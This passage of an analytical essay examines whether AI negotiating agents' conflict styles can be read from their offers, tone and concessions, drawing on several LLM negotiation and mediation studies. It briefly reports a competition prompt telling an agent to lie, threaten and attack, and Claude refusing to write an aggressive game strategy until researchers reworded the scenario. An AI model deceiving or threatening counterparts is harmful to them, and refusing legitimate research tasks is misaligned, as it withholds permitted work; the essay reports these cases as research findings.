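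It doesn't rule out a bias that all the companies' judges share. In the Indonesian dilemmas, GPT-5.4 leaned strongly toward collaborating, but so did Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-Max, which have no connection with OpenAI. Either these models do write more collaborative answers, or GPT-4o-mini labels the careful, balanced prose of any modern assistant as collaborating. Only human readers can determine which explanation is right, and people and LLM judges can rate the same replies quite differently, as Contreras found for responsiveness.

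Human labels are not a perfect standard either. Three coders in Parikh's study, including Parikh, labelled the manner of 50 conversations. Their agreement was only 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, while the six LLM judges reached 0.66. The judges did much better on whether a model had given in, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91 against Parikh's own labels. So even careful readers are less likely to agree on labels that depend more on tone. A researcher who wants to know whether an agent conceded should ask the judge that directly or calculate it from the offers.

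### Wording also affects the other side

One could object that this treats tone as a distraction, when how people talk is part of how they handle conflict. A negotiator who insults the other side is acting competitively, even when making a generous offer.

The jersey disputes between people give this objection some support. When the two sides failed to agree, sellers had typically answered the buyer's anger with anger, and the buyer had then become angrier. When they agreed, sellers had mostly stayed calm and buyers had cooled down. The emotions people expressed predicted almost half of the variation in how they felt about the process and the other person. Hale and colleagues point out that such feelings predict people's later negotiation decisions better than the economic result does. A company that wants to keep buying from the same chair maker therefore has reason to care how its agent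 sounds. Warmer agents also reached more deals in a negotiation competition at MIT.

The disputes don't prove that angry words caused the failures. A seller who refuses every request will anger the buyer and prevent a deal, whatever words either of them uses. GPT-4o also scored the emotions, without an independent human check. The effect of anger depends on the setting too. Hale and colleagues cite earlier research in which anger provoked escalation in disputes but won concessions in ordinary deal-making, where it can signal that a negotiator has reached a limit. The chair purchase is deal-making, so the curt "Still $81" might work better than the friendly version.

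Tone is therefore worth measuring separately, but it can't replace a record of what each side offered. If the friendly message keeps the seller negotiating for three more rounds and the agent never offers more than $81, the wording has helped the agent compete.

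## Can the five styles be read from offers and concessions?

The chair-buying agent's move from $80 to $81.50 is most of what it can give if its limit is $82, and very little if its limit is $100. Reading a conflict style from offers therefore requires knowing what each possible deal is worth to both sides. With people, researchers often have to guess these values. In experiments with AI agents, researchers write the payoffs into the prompts, so they can work out which deals the dual-concern model predicts and compare them with what the agent does.

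### The dual-concern model as a formula

A simple version of the model gives each concern a weight:

U = a × own payoff + b × other side's payoff

Here a is the agent's concern for its own outcome, b is its concern for the other side's, and U is how attractive a deal is to the agent. Suppose the agent and the seller negotiate over two issues. Issue X, the price, is worth 70 points to the agent and 30 to the seller. Issue Y, the delivery date, is worth 30 to the agent and 70 to the seller.

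| Deal | Agent's payoff | Seller's payoff | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes both issues | 100 | 0 | 100a |
| Trade: agent gets X, seller gets Y | 70 | 70 | 70a + 70b |
| Split each issue down the middle | 50 | 50 | 50a + 50b |
| Agent yields both issues | 0 | 100 | 100b |
| No deal | 20 | 20 | 20a + 20b |

The agent prefers taking both issues to trading them when 100a > 70a + 70b, meaning b/a is below 3/7, or about 0.43. It prefers yielding both when 100b > 70a + 70b, meaning b/a is above 7/3, or about 2.33. Between those two values, it prefers the trade. The three ranges correspond to competing, accommodating and collaborating, in that order.

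An agent can therefore collaborate even if it cares twice as much about itself as about the seller (a ratio of 0.5). But the boundaries depend on the payoffs. If the two sides' priorities were closer, at 55 and 45 points, the trade would give each side only 55, and the agent would need a ratio above 9/11 (about 0.82) to prefer trading to taking everything. An agent with a ratio of 0.5 would want to trade in the first negotiation and take everything in the second, even though its concerns were the same.

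People's weights seem to be more lopsided than that. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) had participants choose between pairs of payoffs for themselves and another player, who had no say. Most participants put some weight on a stranger's payoff but weighted their own about nine times as heavily. The fitted formula was more complicated than U, so the figure doesn't transfer exactly, but a ratio of one ninth would put a negotiator well inside the competing range in the example.

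Negotiators with such weights still make deals, because the other side can refuse. The seller gets 20 points without a deal, so it will not accept 0. If the delivery date is divisible, a purely selfish agent can get at most all of X and five sevenths of Y, which gives it about 91 points and leaves the seller with 20. If the seller insists on 70, the selfish agent will accept the trade, since 70 is much better than 20. A completed trade is therefore weak evidence of concern for the other side. The agent's opening demand and how hard the seller had to push are better evidence.

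### Strong and weak concerns can lead to the same deal

Only the ratio b/a affects which deal the agent prefers. The trade has a U of 126 if both weights are 0.9, 70 if both are 0.5, and 14 if both are 0.1. It is the best deal in the table in all three cases, because multiplying both weights by the same number multiplies every U by that number.

On the five-style grid, the agent with high concern for both sides should collaborate, the one with medium concern should compromise, and the one with low concern should avoid the conflict. Someone who saw only their choice of deal could not tell the three apart, and the TKI's ipsative scores would not distinguish them either.

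### Why would anyone split the difference?

In the example, the split is worth 20(a + b) less than the trade, so it is never the best deal for an agent with positive weights. If such an agent settles for the split, something other than the two concerns must explain it.

The agent may not have found the trade. Suppose it makes the common mistake of assuming that the seller shares its priorities. It will then believe that the trade is worth 70 to itself and 30 to the seller, and that every deal is worth 100 in total. If it cares equally about both sides, it will consider all these deals equally good and may well choose the split because it looks even. It then compromises despite having a collaborator's concerns, because it is wrong about the seller's priorities.

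The effort of searching for the trade may also outweigh the gain the agent expects from it. If s is that effort, measured in the same units as the gain, the agent searches only when 20(a + b) is greater than s. When s is 20, an agent whose weights are both 0.9 will search because it gains 36 from the trade, while one whose weights are both 0.4 would gain only 16 and will settle for the split. Including this effort makes the formula distinguish collaborating from compromising again, and it fits Pruitt and Rubin's view that compromise is often half-hearted problem solving.

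A fairness norm such as "meet halfway on every issue" could also produce the split. A preference for equal payoffs wouldn't be enough, because the trade also gives both sides equal payoffs, at 70 each. Meeting halfway is easier to apply than equal payoffs when neither side knows what the deal is worth to the other.

The same conclusion holds for haggling over a single price, but for a different reason. One side gains exactly what the other loses, so the formula is highest at one extreme price or the other unless a and b are equal, in which case every price is equally good. The $14 wage settlement is therefore mostly evidence of bargaining power and norms.

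### Avoiding a conflict and walking away from a bad deal

Low concern doesn't produce avoidance in this formula either. Ending without a deal is worth 20(a + b), which is less than the trade's 70(a + b) however small the weights are. Avoidance appears only if bargaining lowers the agent's score by some amount c, for example because it takes effort or is unpleasant. An agent that would prefer the trade gains 50(a + b) over no deal, so it should negotiate when 50(a + b) exceeds c. If c is 20, an agent with both weights at 0.9 would gain 90, so it negotiates, while one with both weights at 0.1 would gain only 10, so it stays away.

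The penalty for negotiating has to be one that the weights don't multiply. Suppose an experimenter tries to provoke avoidance by deducting 20 points from the agent's own payoff if it negotiates. Those points are worth 20a to the agent, so it should negotiate whenever 50(a + b) is greater than 20a. That is true for any positive weights, so an indifferent agent negotiates just as readily as one that cares a great deal.

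People have reasons to avoid conflict, since arguments are tiring and many people dislike them. It is unclear whether a language-model agent has any comparable reason. If it stalls or ends the talks early, it may well be following an instruction to be brief or failing to follow the protocol, so low concern for both sides would be hard to establish from the transcript alone.

Walking away can also be an agent's most assertive move. Suppose another supplier's offer is worth 95 points to the agent, while the seller's outside option is still 20. Any deal that gives the seller at least 20 gives the agent at most about 91, so a self-interested agent should leave. Leaving is better than the 70–70 trade when 95a + 20b > 70a + 70b, which means b/a is below 0.5. The agent leaves because it puts much more weight on its own payoff than on the seller's, but the five-style grid would count this exit as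 avoiding.

### Social value orientation and its one angle

The other side's power to refuse makes offers hard to interpret, so researchers often measure the ratio of the two concerns in choices that nobody can refuse. Social value orientation comes from such choices. In the most common version, the Slider Measure by Ryan Murphy and colleagues, a respondent answers six questions by choosing from a range of allocations between themselves and another person, with payoffs from 15 to 100. The result is an angle:

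angle = arctan((average payoff to other − 50) ÷ (average payoff to self − 50))

Someone who keeps 90 points on average and gives 60 has an angle of arctan(10/40), or about 14 degrees. Someone who keeps 80 and gives 80 is at 45 degrees. Caring only about oneself gives an angle near 0, and an angle below 0 means preferring that the other person get less.

If respondents with weights a and b in the formula could choose any point on a circle around the allocation (50, 50), they would pick the point in the direction of those weights, and their angle would be arctan(b/a). At angles below about 23 degrees, the agent in the chair example would want both issues, and above about 67 degrees it would yield both. The lower threshold happens to be close to 22.45 degrees, the Slider Measure's usual boundary between individualistic and prosocial people.

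Social value orientation is an angle, so it shows the relative size of the weights an agent puts on its own and the other side's outcomes, but not how large they are. An agent with both weights at 0.9 and one with both at 0.1 are each at 45 degrees, so collaborating, compromising and avoiding all have the same orientation. The measure can separate competing and accommodating from the other styles, but it cannot place an agent on a two-axis grid. At the competing end it is more precise than the grid, because it distinguishes indifference to the other side from a wish to see it lose. Stanley and colleagues found that such antisocial preferences are more common than earlier estimates suggested.

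Even a choice that nobody can refuse may have several motives behind it. Stanley and colleagues started from a formula that adds two terms to the two weights, one for disliking being behind (envy) and one for disliking being ahead (guilt). Suppose an agent puts a weight of 1 on its own payoff and none on the seller's, but loses 0.4 points of U for every point by which it is ahead. Taking both issues is then worth 100 − 40 = 60 to it, and the trade is worth 70, so it chooses the trade even though it doesn't value the seller's payoff. To tell guilt apart from concern for the seller, a researcher would need a choice in which the seller is already ahead. An agent that values the seller's payoff will still want to raise it, while one that only dislikes being ahead has no reason to.

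The same experiments give a reason to doubt that people sort each other into anything like five types. Participants also predicted other players' choices. A model in which people hold beliefs about another person's exact weights and update them after each choice fitted these predictions better than over 15,000 models in which people assign others to discrete types.

For language models, the angle is less reliable. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with the Slider Measure. Their scores changed with the order of the options and with whether the prompt told the model to answer as a participant or to predict a participant's choice. The models' choices in a game changed less between these two prompts, but differed a lot from model to model.

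The game shows how easily concern can be confused with expectations. Two players take turns deciding whether to stop and take 75 percent of a pot, leaving 25 percent for the other, or to pass and let the pot grow. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. If the first player stops at once, it gets 30 and the second gets 10. If the first player passes and the second stops, they get 20 and 60, so the first player loses 10 points by passing and the second gains 50. By the formula, a ratio above 0.2 is enough to justify passing. But a selfish first player will also pass if it expects the second player to pass, because it can then stop on the third turn and take 90.

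GPT-5.1 always passed in a version of the game that ended with an equal division, while GPT-5.4 always stopped from the third turn on. The models may have differed in how much weight they gave the other player's outcome, or in how they expected the other player to behave. When Saponara and colleagues told the models what social value orientation to adopt, the more prosocial profiles generally passed more often. The models can evidently act on a stated ratio of concerns, but this doesn't mean that they have a stable ratio of their own.

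### Measuring how far an agent concedes

Researchers who build bargaining software have mostly measured concessions directly, without measuring concerns. *Towards a Quantitative Concession-Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies* (Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker, 2011) tested 13 programs, including the seven entrants in a 2010 competition for negotiating agents. None of the programs used language. Each exchanged offers with two very simple opponents. One, called Hardliner, repeated its own ideal deal until time ran out. The other lowered its demands at a steady rate.

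They scored each program by its concession rate. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, the rate is

concession rate = (1 − lowest payoff demanded) ÷ (1 − payoff from yielding fully)

The lowest payoff demanded is the smallest payoff the program asked for in any of its offers. Yielding fully means giving the other side its ideal deal, and a program that asks for less than it would get from that deal still has a rate of 1. A program that never lowers its demand has a rate of 0. In the chair example, yielding fully gives the agent 0 points, so an agent whose lowest demand was 70 points has a rate of 0.3.

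The two rates, one against each opponent, give four types.

| Type | Against the conceding opponent | Against Hardliner | Example and its two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor | holds firm | holds firm | Agent K: 0.12, 0.18 |
| Matcher | concedes | holds firm | Simple Nice Tit for Tat: 0.42, 0.01 |
| Inverter | holds firm | concedes | Yushu: 0.11, 0.95 |
| Conceder | concedes | concedes | Agent Smith: 0.46, 1.00 |

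Competitors resemble the competing style and conceders the accommodating one. Matchers and inverters fit none of the five styles, because their behavior depends on their opponent. The types show this dependence, which a single style label would miss. Against Hardliner, a matcher and a competitor look the same, and someone who saw only that negotiation would call both competing. Baarslag and colleagues note that Kenneth Thomas's five modes describe what a person intends, whereas their own types describe how a program responds to others. They also admit that the boundaries between their types are arbitrary.

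The top four programs in the competition all conceded little to the opponent that kept lowering its demands, with concession rates of 0.20 or less. Against Hardliner, their rates ranged from 0.18 for Agent K to 0.95 for Yushu. A high rate against Hardliner isn't necessarily a sign of a soft style, because both sides got nothing if they reached the deadline without a deal, so even a poor deal was better than none.

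One weakness of the concession rate as a measure of style is that it uses only the lowest demand and so ignores timing. Two of the programs, Boulware and Conceder, lower their demands on a fixed schedule. Halfway through the negotiation, Boulware still asks for about 97 percent of the range between its best and worst deals, while Conceder has dropped to about 29 percent. Most people would call Boulware stubborn and Conceder quick to give in, but both have a concession rate of 1.00 against Hardliner because they had given in to it completely by the deadline.

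More seriously, the rate measures what an agent gives up, not what the other side receives. In the chair example, an agent that goes from demanding both issues to proposing the trade has a rate of 0.3, while one that proposes splitting both issues has a rate of 0.5. The split looks more generous, although it gives the seller 50 points and the trade gives it 70. By this measure, a skilled collaborator could appear more competitive than an agent that just splits the issues.

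Random Walker had the highest rates in the study, at 0.97 and 1.00. Baarslag and colleagues describe it as one of the most cooperative strategies possible, but it picks its offers at random, without regard to either side's preferences. Eventually it makes an offer that is very bad for itself, which counts as a full concession.

### Labeling each offer by what it does for both sides

A fuller record shows how each offer changes both sides' payoffs from the agent's previous offer. Researchers in automated negotiation use these changes to distinguish concessions, which lower the agent's payoff and raise the other side's, from selfish steps and from steps that raise or lower both payoffs. The table shows these distinctions for the chair example.

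| Previous offer | New offer | Change for agent | Change for seller | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes both | Agent gives up Y | −30 | +70 | concession |
| Agent takes both | Split each issue | −50 | +50 | concession |
| Agent takes both | Agent gives up X | −70 | +30 | concession |
| Split each issue | Agent gets X, seller gets Y | +20 | +20 | better for both |
| Split each issue | Agent gets Y, seller gets X | −20 | −20 | worse for both |
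| Agent gets X, seller gets Y | Agent takes both | +30 | −70 | selfish |

The first three steps are all concessions, but they aren't equally good ones. Giving up the delivery date helps the seller more than twice as much as it hurts the agent, while giving up the price helps the seller less than half as much as it hurts the agent. An agent that gives up the price is very generous by its own reckoning but offers the seller little. It has made a factual mistake about either the seller's priorities or its own.

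The step from the split to the trade is the clearest sign of problem solving, but it doesn't show whether the agent cares about the other side. Both payoffs rise by 20, so a completely selfish agent that saw the opportunity would also take it. The step that makes both sides worse off is the same attempt with the priorities reversed.

Labels like these require both sides' payoffs, which researchers may not have for real negotiations. Classifying steps issue by issue requires less information. Filzmoser and Vetschera (2008), in *A Classification of Bargaining Steps and their Impact on Negotiation Outcomes*, classified steps by combining the changes on individual issues, and applied this method to several years of negotiations between people on an internet platform. Logrolling, or conceding on one issue in exchange for gains on another, had a strong positive effect on outcomes, while hard tactics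 such as insisting on the same position had a negative effect. The analysis was exploratory and used past negotiations, so part of this may be reverse causation, with people refusing to move because the talks were going badly.

Of the five styles, competing is the one the labels help most to identify. A long run of selfish steps and repeated offers is hard to explain as anything other than competing when the agent has a poor outside option and knows what the other side wants. Collaborating is harder to establish because the agent must want a deal that suits both sides and also be able to find one.

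### When better planning looks like greater concern

The best evidence on this problem comes from *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a study of a large set of negotiations between language models. It adapted cases from business-school courses and gave each side private instructions, a payoff for every possible deal and an outside option. It measured the joint gain, which is the total both sides earned above their outside options, as a fraction of the largest joint gain possible. In the chair example, the trade is worth 140 points in total and the outside options are worth 40, so the largest possible joint gain is 100. The trade scores 1, and the split, with a gain of 60, scores 0.6.

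In one case, a recruiter and a job candidate negotiate over six issues, including the start date, city, salary and signing bonus. Each model negotiated against a copy of itself 20 times. Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 0.800 of the possible joint gain, significantly less than the 0.874 that 23 pairs of trained business students reached. When Zhu and colleagues gave it added planning support, its score rose to 0.903, a gain of about $7,400 on a maximum of roughly $71,500.

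Before each message, one prompt in the planning support had Opus summarize the offers so far and estimate which issues mattered most to its opponent. A second had it plan its next message, aiming for the highest value it could get by giving up things that mattered little to it and a lot to the opponent. These are instructions for selfish logrolling, and they didn't ask Opus to care about the other side. If both copies follow them, the joint gain rises even though neither has any more concern for the other than before. Someone who inferred concern from outcomes would still conclude that Opus had gone from compromising to collaborating.

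The experiment shows that a low joint gain was not evidence of low concern, although Opus might not have found the trades by thinking longer on its own, since the support told it to look for them. Without the support, Opus's results also varied less than those of any other model in the study, so anyone checking for consistency would have thought they were seeing a stable style.

The support made little difference to GPT-5, whose joint gain was 0.960 without it and 0.970 with it. GPT-5 was the best of the 13 models at creating value with a copy of itself, and it also took the largest average share of the gains against other models, at 58 percent. Skill at negotiating would explain both results. They conflict if they are read as signs of concern, because the first suggests a collaborator and the second a competitor. An LLM judge that rated the models on qualities such as integrity and collaboration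 gave GPT-5 nearly the highest score of the 13, so its manner didn't reveal how much it was taking.

The shares also depended heavily on the kind of negotiation. These are the average shares that two of the models took from their opponents, without planning support.

| Model | Several issues | Single price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59% | 45% |
| o4-mini-high | 37% | 51% |

In negotiations over several issues, Opus took more than any other model and o4-mini-high took less than any other. When only a price was at stake, o4-mini-high did better than Opus. If each model had a fixed ratio of concern for itself to concern for others, the more selfish of the two should have taken more in both settings. It seems more likely that haggling and making trades are different skills, and that the two models are good at different ones, than that the models' concerns change with the number of issues.

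Bad deals can be misread in the same way. Four models (ERNIE-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok-3) sometimes accepted terms worse than their own outside options, in 2 to 5 percent of their deals. In a person this would look like accommodating, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that the models may be too eager to close a deal. But the same four were by far the worst at working out their own payoffs. They correctly reported the value of the final agreement 5 to 45 percent of the time, while every other model did so at least 80 percent of the time. Almost all their bad deals came from negotiations over several issues, where they had to add up points, rather than from haggling over a single price.

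Many models also fail to recognize when they should leave a negotiation. To choose the 13, Zhu and colleagues first tested 232 models on a property sale in which no agreement could satisfy both sides, because the buyer needed to redevelop a house and the seller would never allow it. Only 149 models ended all six of their attempts without a deal. On the five-style grid, those 149 would count as avoiding and the rest as more cooperative, even though the 149 had understood the case and the others had missed its main point at least once.

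## What happens when an agent is told to use a style?

The same offer can have several causes, so an agent's offers are ambiguous evidence of its style. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by writing a style into an agent's prompt and comparing it with agents that have no such instruction. They have done this in simulated mediations, simple games and a large negotiation competition. The instructions usually change what agents do, but not always in the way the five-style grid predicts.

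### All five styles in Chinese civil disputes

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, tested instructions for all five TKI modes. They simulated more than 14,000 mediations with their system, AgentMediation, which is based on 330 civil disputes from a database of the Supreme People's Court of China. Language models play the mediator and the two to six parties in each mediation.

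The parties first state their claims. The mediator then receives the facts of the case and proposes a solution, which the parties can accept, reject or try to change over several rounds. At the end, the mediator writes a final solution and each party marks it "accept", "uncertain" or "reject". The mediation counts as a success only if every party accepts.

The table shows how often mediation succeeded when one party had a style instruction.

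| Instruction to one party | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Compromising | 95% |
| Collaborating | 93% |
| Accommodating | 88% |
| None | 82% |
| Avoiding | 54% |
| Competing | 29% |

When all the parties were told to use the competing style, the success rate fell to 11 percent. One competing party cut the rate from 82 to 29 percent, which is about 35 percent of its former level. A second cut of the same proportion would bring it to about 10 percent, so the result is close to what we would expect if each competing party blocked agreement independently. There is little sign that two competing agents provoke each other into a worse conflict than their separate instructions would produce.

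The difference between compromising and collaborating is too small to mean much. If each rate comes from one pass through the 330 disputes, sampling error alone could easily produce a gap of two percentage points. Agents with the two instructions may still have behaved differently, because the success rate only counts acceptances. A collaborator should find trades that a compromiser misses, but Chen and colleagues could not measure this because they did not assign points to the possible settlements. The mediator also proposes a solution before the bargaining starts, which leaves less for a collaborator to do.

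Chen and colleagues also had the parties rate their satisfaction, which might have distinguished the two styles. But the automatic satisfaction scores agreed poorly with legal experts' scores (kappa = 0.358), so a small difference in satisfaction would be hard to trust.

The low rate for avoiding is partly a result of the scoring. Chen and colleagues define avoiding as withdrawing from the conflict, and a party that withdraws has no obvious reason to choose "accept" over "uncertain". The mediation fails if the party gives either of the two answers other than "accept". An avoiding party that declines to engage can therefore produce the same result as a competing party that refuses to give way.

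Agents given no style instruction settled 82 percent of the time, much closer to the rates for the three more cooperative styles than to the rate for competing. This may reflect a cooperative default, but a mediator was also urging them toward a solution. When legal experts compared simulated and human mediations of 20 disputes, they thought the simulated parties communicated more effectively in half of them and the human parties in only one. Real disputants might therefore be harder to bring to agreement.

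### Difficult parties as a test for mediators

Yun, Park and colleagues' *SoCRATES* (2026) uses style instructions to test the mediator. The researchers had AI agents search the web for real disputes in eight fields, including healthcare and international relations, and turn them into scenarios. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the parties. The researchers kept 40 scenarios in which the parties failed to agree three times in a row without a mediator, then made versions with a competing, avoiding or accommodating posture. They left out collaborating and compromising.

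They scored each mediator by how much of the remaining disagreement it removed:

consensus gain = (consensus with mediator − consensus without) ÷ (1 − consensus without)

Consensus is scored from 0 to 1, and the best of eight mediators closed only about a third of the gap. Results varied sharply across the five features the researchers changed: conflict style, number of parties, length of the dispute's history, emotional reactivity and culture.

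The formula measures the mediator's contribution, not the effect of the style. Suppose accommodating parties reach a consensus of 0.8 on their own and 0.85 with a mediator, while competing parties go from 0.2 to 0.4. The formula gives a gain of 25 percent in both cases, although the accommodating parties end up far closer to agreement. Studying the effect of the style instructions would require looking at the scores without a mediator.

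Yun and colleagues put the conflict style in the background text, which the mediator can read, so the mediator doesn't have to infer from the conversation that a party is avoiding the issue. In ordinary mediation, that inference is often the hard part, because a silent party may be avoiding the conflict, considering an offer or waiting for a better one.

### When cooperative and neutral prompts give the same play

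A style instruction may have little effect because the model already uses that style. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, found a clear case in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

The researchers asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for 1,000 rounds of the game. GPT-4o then turned the strategies into computer programs, which played against each other. The table shows how often GPT-4o's strategies cooperated.

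| Attitude in the prompt | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 30% | 26% | 28% |
| Cooperative | 37% | 100% | 99% |
| Neutral | 42% | 99% | 99% |

The cooperative and neutral strategies were nearly the same. Both usually began by cooperating and then roughly copied the other player's previous move, a strategy called tit-for-tat. Neither was accommodating in the TKI's sense, since an accommodating player would have kept cooperating with an aggressive one.

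This doesn't show that the models care about the other player. Tit-for-tat is famous for winning computer tournaments of this game in the 1980s, so a model asked for a good strategy may simply recommend a well-known one. Willis and colleagues disguised the game as other situations, such as talks about trade protocols, and the models still wrote strategies based on game theory.

The similarity between cooperative and neutral strategies also depended on how the researchers prompted Claude. With the simple prompt, pairs of either kind earned almost exactly 3 points per round. When Claude criticized its own strategy and rewrote it, cooperative pairs averaged 2.86 points and neutral pairs averaged 2.50.

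The aggressive instruction changed behavior much more, but it didn't always help the agent. GPT-4o's aggressive strategies scored 2.09 points per round against its cooperative ones, which scored 1.55. Claude's aggressive strategies scored 1.42 against opponents that scored 1.41, so they made both sides worse off without gaining an advantage. Claude also often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about academics sharing findings. The researchers had to change the scenario to commercial engineering before it would comply.

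### Giving a model someone else's concerns

An instruction can also specify how much weight to put on the other side's payoff. Saponara and colleagues did this by giving eight models the social value orientations of people who had played the game with the growing pot, in which players take turns choosing whether to pass or to stop and take 75 percent. They then compared how likely the models and the people were to stop at each turn. If nobody stopped, the players divided the pot equally in one version of the game and got nothing in the other.

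Telling the models the orientations made their play more like people's. The average difference from the human stopping probabilities fell from 0.46 to 0.28 in the version with the equal division, and from 0.32 to 0.24 in the version that ended with nothing. Even so, in the second version, an agent that flipped a coin at every turn would have matched people better than six of the eight models.

The final turn of that version gives the best evidence that the models were applying the orientation to the payoffs. On earlier turns, more prosocial profiles made the models less likely to stop. On the final turn, passing leaves both players with nothing, so someone who cares about the other player should stop, and more prosocial profiles did make stopping slightly more likely. If the models had merely learned to associate "prosocial" with passing, those profiles would have made stopping less likely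 on that turn too.

It is less clear how well every model understood the game. GPT-5.4-Mini came closest to human play in the version with the equal division, but it had less than a 23 percent chance of passing the comprehension test that the human players took. It struggled mainly with one question, so it may have understood most of the rules. Still, matching human behavior well does not prove that the model reasoned about the game as people do.

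### Warmth and dominance in the MIT competition

The most extensive evidence on instructed styles in bargaining comes from a competition that MIT held in February 2025. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2026, reports on 180,098 negotiations between agents whose prompts came from 278 entrants. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the prompts were the main difference between them.

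In a preliminary round, the agents haggled over a used table. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated an employment contract, a rental contract and the price of a used chair. The contracts covered several issues, so the agents could give way on one to gain on another. Each agent faced every other agent in the round.

Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score every prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth and dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being firm and advocating for one's own interests, for example by opening with an ambitious demand. One of the researchers independently scored a fifth of the prompts, and the two sets of scores agreed well, at 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance.

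Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals in all four negotiations. The table shows how a 50-point increase in either score changed what an agent gained, first across all its negotiations and then only in those that ended in a deal. The figures are calculated from the study's regression coefficients, and "unclear" means the estimate was not statistically significant.

| Negotiation | Warmth, all | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all | Dominance, deals only |
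|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | +$6 | −$6 | unclear | unclear |
| Chair | +$3 | unclear | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment | +112 points | −33 points | unclear | +28 points |
| Rental | +226 points | −90 points | unclear | unclear |

Warm agents usually earned less per deal but more overall because they made more deals. In the employment negotiation, an agent that failed to reach a deal received 500 points. The average agent reached a deal 69 percent of the time and earned 1,634 points, so an average deal must have been worth about 2,140. Eight more deals in every hundred negotiations would therefore produce nearly all of the 112-point gain, even after the loss of 33 points per deal.

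Warmth appeared to increase the total value that the two sides created, but this too was because warmer agents made more deals. Among negotiations that ended in agreement, warmer agents did not create significantly more value.

Dominance had a less consistent effect. More dominant agents claimed more in the negotiations over the chair and the employment contract, but not clearly more in the other two. Warmth and dominance together explained no more than 1 percent of the variation in what agents earned from one negotiation to the next. The effects are real on average, but a seller who knew an agent's two scores could predict very little about the outcome of a particular negotiation.

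The entrants also chose their own prompts, so the study doesn't establish that warmth caused the extra deals. People who wrote warm prompts may have included other useful advice. A 50-point increase in warmth also went with about 0.2 more questions per message, and questions can reveal what the other side wants. Just adding polite phrases to another agent's messages might not have the same effect.

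### Did the other side object to the tone or the price?

One entrant wrote a prompt called "The Art of the Deal", which instructed the agent to lie, threaten and attack. The prompt scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that other agents routinely walked away from the agent using it, and treats this as evidence that rudeness fails even against machines.

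The published transcript supports a simpler explanation. The agent, as the seller, could otherwise get $40 for the chair from a store, where the buyer could get a similar one for $120. The buyer offered $120, but the agent mocked the offer and held out for $140. A sensible buyer would have left however politely the agent had asked for $140, because the store charged less.

Tone may still matter when the price is acceptable. But Jared Curhan, one of the study's researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay even if the other is disrespectful. To separate the effects of tone and terms, researchers would have to give agents the same offers in different words.

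Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its prompt included instructions to build rapport and show empathy, but also to open with an extreme demand and use what it learned to get as much value as possible. As the seller, it praised the buyer's plans for the living room and eventually sold the chair with a small cushion for $126, when the buyer could have paid $120 at the store. On the five-style grid, this sale looks more like competing than collaborating, despite the friendly tone.

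The agent called "Loser" was prompted only to be the worst negotiator possible, and it scored 0 on both warmth and dominance. If those two measures matched the grid's axes, it should have avoided the negotiation or done as little as possible. Instead, it demanded $200 for the chair, repeated the demand twice and kept refusing to lower it until the buyer left. Its offers alone would look extremely competitive.

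### Do warmth and dominance work better together?

The dual-concern model predicts that caring about the other side helps most when a negotiator also resists yielding. To test this kind of prediction with the MIT data, a researcher would need the last term in this formula:

value created = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + β₃ × warmth × dominance

Without the interaction term, the formula assumes that an extra point of warmth has the same effect in a timid agent as in a forceful one, so the effect of being high on both is the sum of the two separate effects. A positive β₃ would mean that the combined effect is larger than that sum.

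The main analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues leaves out this interaction term, so it cannot test the prediction. They include the term in their supplement and find no positive effect on value created. Across all negotiations, the estimates were −0.05 for the employment contract and −0.03 for the rental contract, and neither was statistically significant. Among completed deals, the estimates were −0.003 for the employment contract, which was significant, and −0.002 for the rental contract, which was not.

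That significant result points slightly against the prediction. In completed employment deals, each point of warmth added about 0.29 points of value when dominance was 0, but almost nothing when dominance was 100. These amounts are tiny, since a typical deal was worth about 4,290 points to the two sides together. "Therapist 2.0" did well on every measure, according to MIT Sloan, but an agent can do well by benefiting separately from warmth and dominance, without any extra benefit from combining them.

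The test was also unlikely to detect a benefit among completed deals, because agents that reached an agreement created almost the same total value whatever their prompts said. The total value of employment deals typically differed from the predicted value by only about 87 points, or 2 percent, which left little variation for an interaction to explain.

A more basic problem with treating this as a test of the dual-concern model is that warmth is not the same as concern for the other side's outcome, although dominance is fairly close to assertiveness. A prompt can score high on warmth because it tells the agent to show empathy, even if the purpose is to learn the other side's limit and push toward it. A better test would tell some agents how much the other side's payoff should count, some not to accept less than a certain amount, some both, and some neither.

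### Tactics that don't fit a style

Some of the competition's most successful agents used methods that don't clearly fit anywhere on the grid. The overall winner, NegoMate, had instructions to analyze its goals, the importance of each issue and the other side's likely priorities before negotiating, and to keep this analysis hidden. It ranked first for points earned, second for the impression it left on the other side and third for value created. Those results would fit a collaborator, but better preparation could also explain them, without any greater concern for the other side. The same is true of the better deals Claude Opus 4.5 made with planning support.

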